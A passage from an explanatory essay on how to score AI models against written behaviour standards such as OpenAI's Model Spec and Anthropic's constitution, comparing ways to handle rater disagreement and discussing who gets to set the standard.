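OpenAI's published scores fill only one column of such a table. Guo and Wolfe scored every model against the recent Spec and acknowledge that some of the improvement was expected, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI calls this effect small but gives no figure. Outsiders could estimate it, because OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announces a public repository for successive versions of the Spec.

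The same method would be harder to apply to Anthropic's current constitution, which replaced the earlier version in January 2026. It relies more on explaining the company's reasons and less on fixed rules, so graders have more to interpret. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also notes that some specialised models don't fully fit the document. A record of scores should therefore state the document's date and which models it was meant for.

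### Four ways to handle a lasting dispute

When clearer wording and better training have not ended a disagreement, a team still has several usable references. They support different claims.

| Approach | What the team keeps | What a score can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare one convention | A dated rule and one label per item | Compliance with that rule | People who reject the rule may not care about the score |
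| Keep the distribution | The share of raters who chose each label, and who they were | How closely a judge reflects those raters | Needs many raters and gives no verdict |
| Use several references | Separate labels for each group or document | Compliance with each standard | Somebody has to choose which standards to include |
| Claim only consistency | A judge's earlier scores for stored outputs | Whether the judge has changed | Cannot show whether the judge was ever right |

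Netflix declared a convention when it made its own experts' guidelines the source of truth for the judge that Kong and colleagues describe. This suits a company checking its own product, with the authority to decide what it wants. The score should include the name and date of the rule, as a hardness value does. For example, "87% compliance with the August 2026 Model Spec" is much clearer than "87% safe".

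Keeping the distribution would have exposed the changed judge in the January and June example, but estimating it precisely takes many raters. If 60% of people accept a reply, the share in a random panel of ten has a standard uncertainty of 15 percentage points. With the 123 raters in DICES, it would be about 4. A fresh panel of ten for each of 200 anchors reduces the uncertainty in the average to about 1 point. If the same ten people label all 200 and each tends to give the same verdict on every anchor, it stays close to 15, because the panel's sampling error repeats each time.

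When a question has more than one good answer, Aledhari and colleagues recommend rating each response against several valid references. The team can then use the score for the closest match, so that a good answer isn't penalised for resembling only one of them. Several references also help when people disagree about values, but the team should then report the scores separately. If it used only the closest match, a reply would pass as long as it satisfied one group, however strongly the others objected. If it averaged the scores, a reply that one group always accepts and another always rejects would look the same as one that divides both groups evenly.

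The team can avoid the dispute by claiming only that its judge scores consistently. Re-scoring stored replies can show whether the judge has changed, regardless of which raters were right about those replies. The team can do this alongside any of the other approaches. Consistency isn't enough for deciding whether to release a model, though, because that decision requires a standard that somebody is prepared to defend.

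### Who sets the convention

A convention can favour whoever sets it. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, a Washington Free Beacon article about the ethicists who shape Claude's conscience, Sibarium (2026) reports that Anthropic's 84-page constitution is meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character". People who define those terms differently from Anthropic may object that a developer should not set the standard for its own model.

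OpenAI's account of its process gives this objection some support. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour between the present and three months ahead, so the standard depends partly on what its models can soon achieve. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either the behaviour or the Spec. A laboratory that found its reference weight 5 mg too heavy could not fix the error by redefining the gram. OpenAI also built the models in its published test, wrote the rubrics and supplied the judge.

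One reply is that developers have to choose some standard, and a published one is easier to challenge than a private one. OpenAI argues that a public Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. It has also consulted outsiders, including about 1,000 people in a pilot, and the September 2025 update included changes based on public input. But the company's staff approve the final text. Metrology has a stronger safeguard, because governments jointly define the kilogram under a treaty instead of leaving it to the firms that make scales.

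Scoring under both versions offers some protection even when the developer controls the text. If a company relaxes a rule that its model keeps breaking, the model's score will rise under the new version but stay the same under the old one. Outsiders can also apply their own standards. A consumer group that disagreed with OpenAI's rubrics could rewrite them for the same 596 prompts, choose a judge from another company and publish its scores next to OpenAI's.
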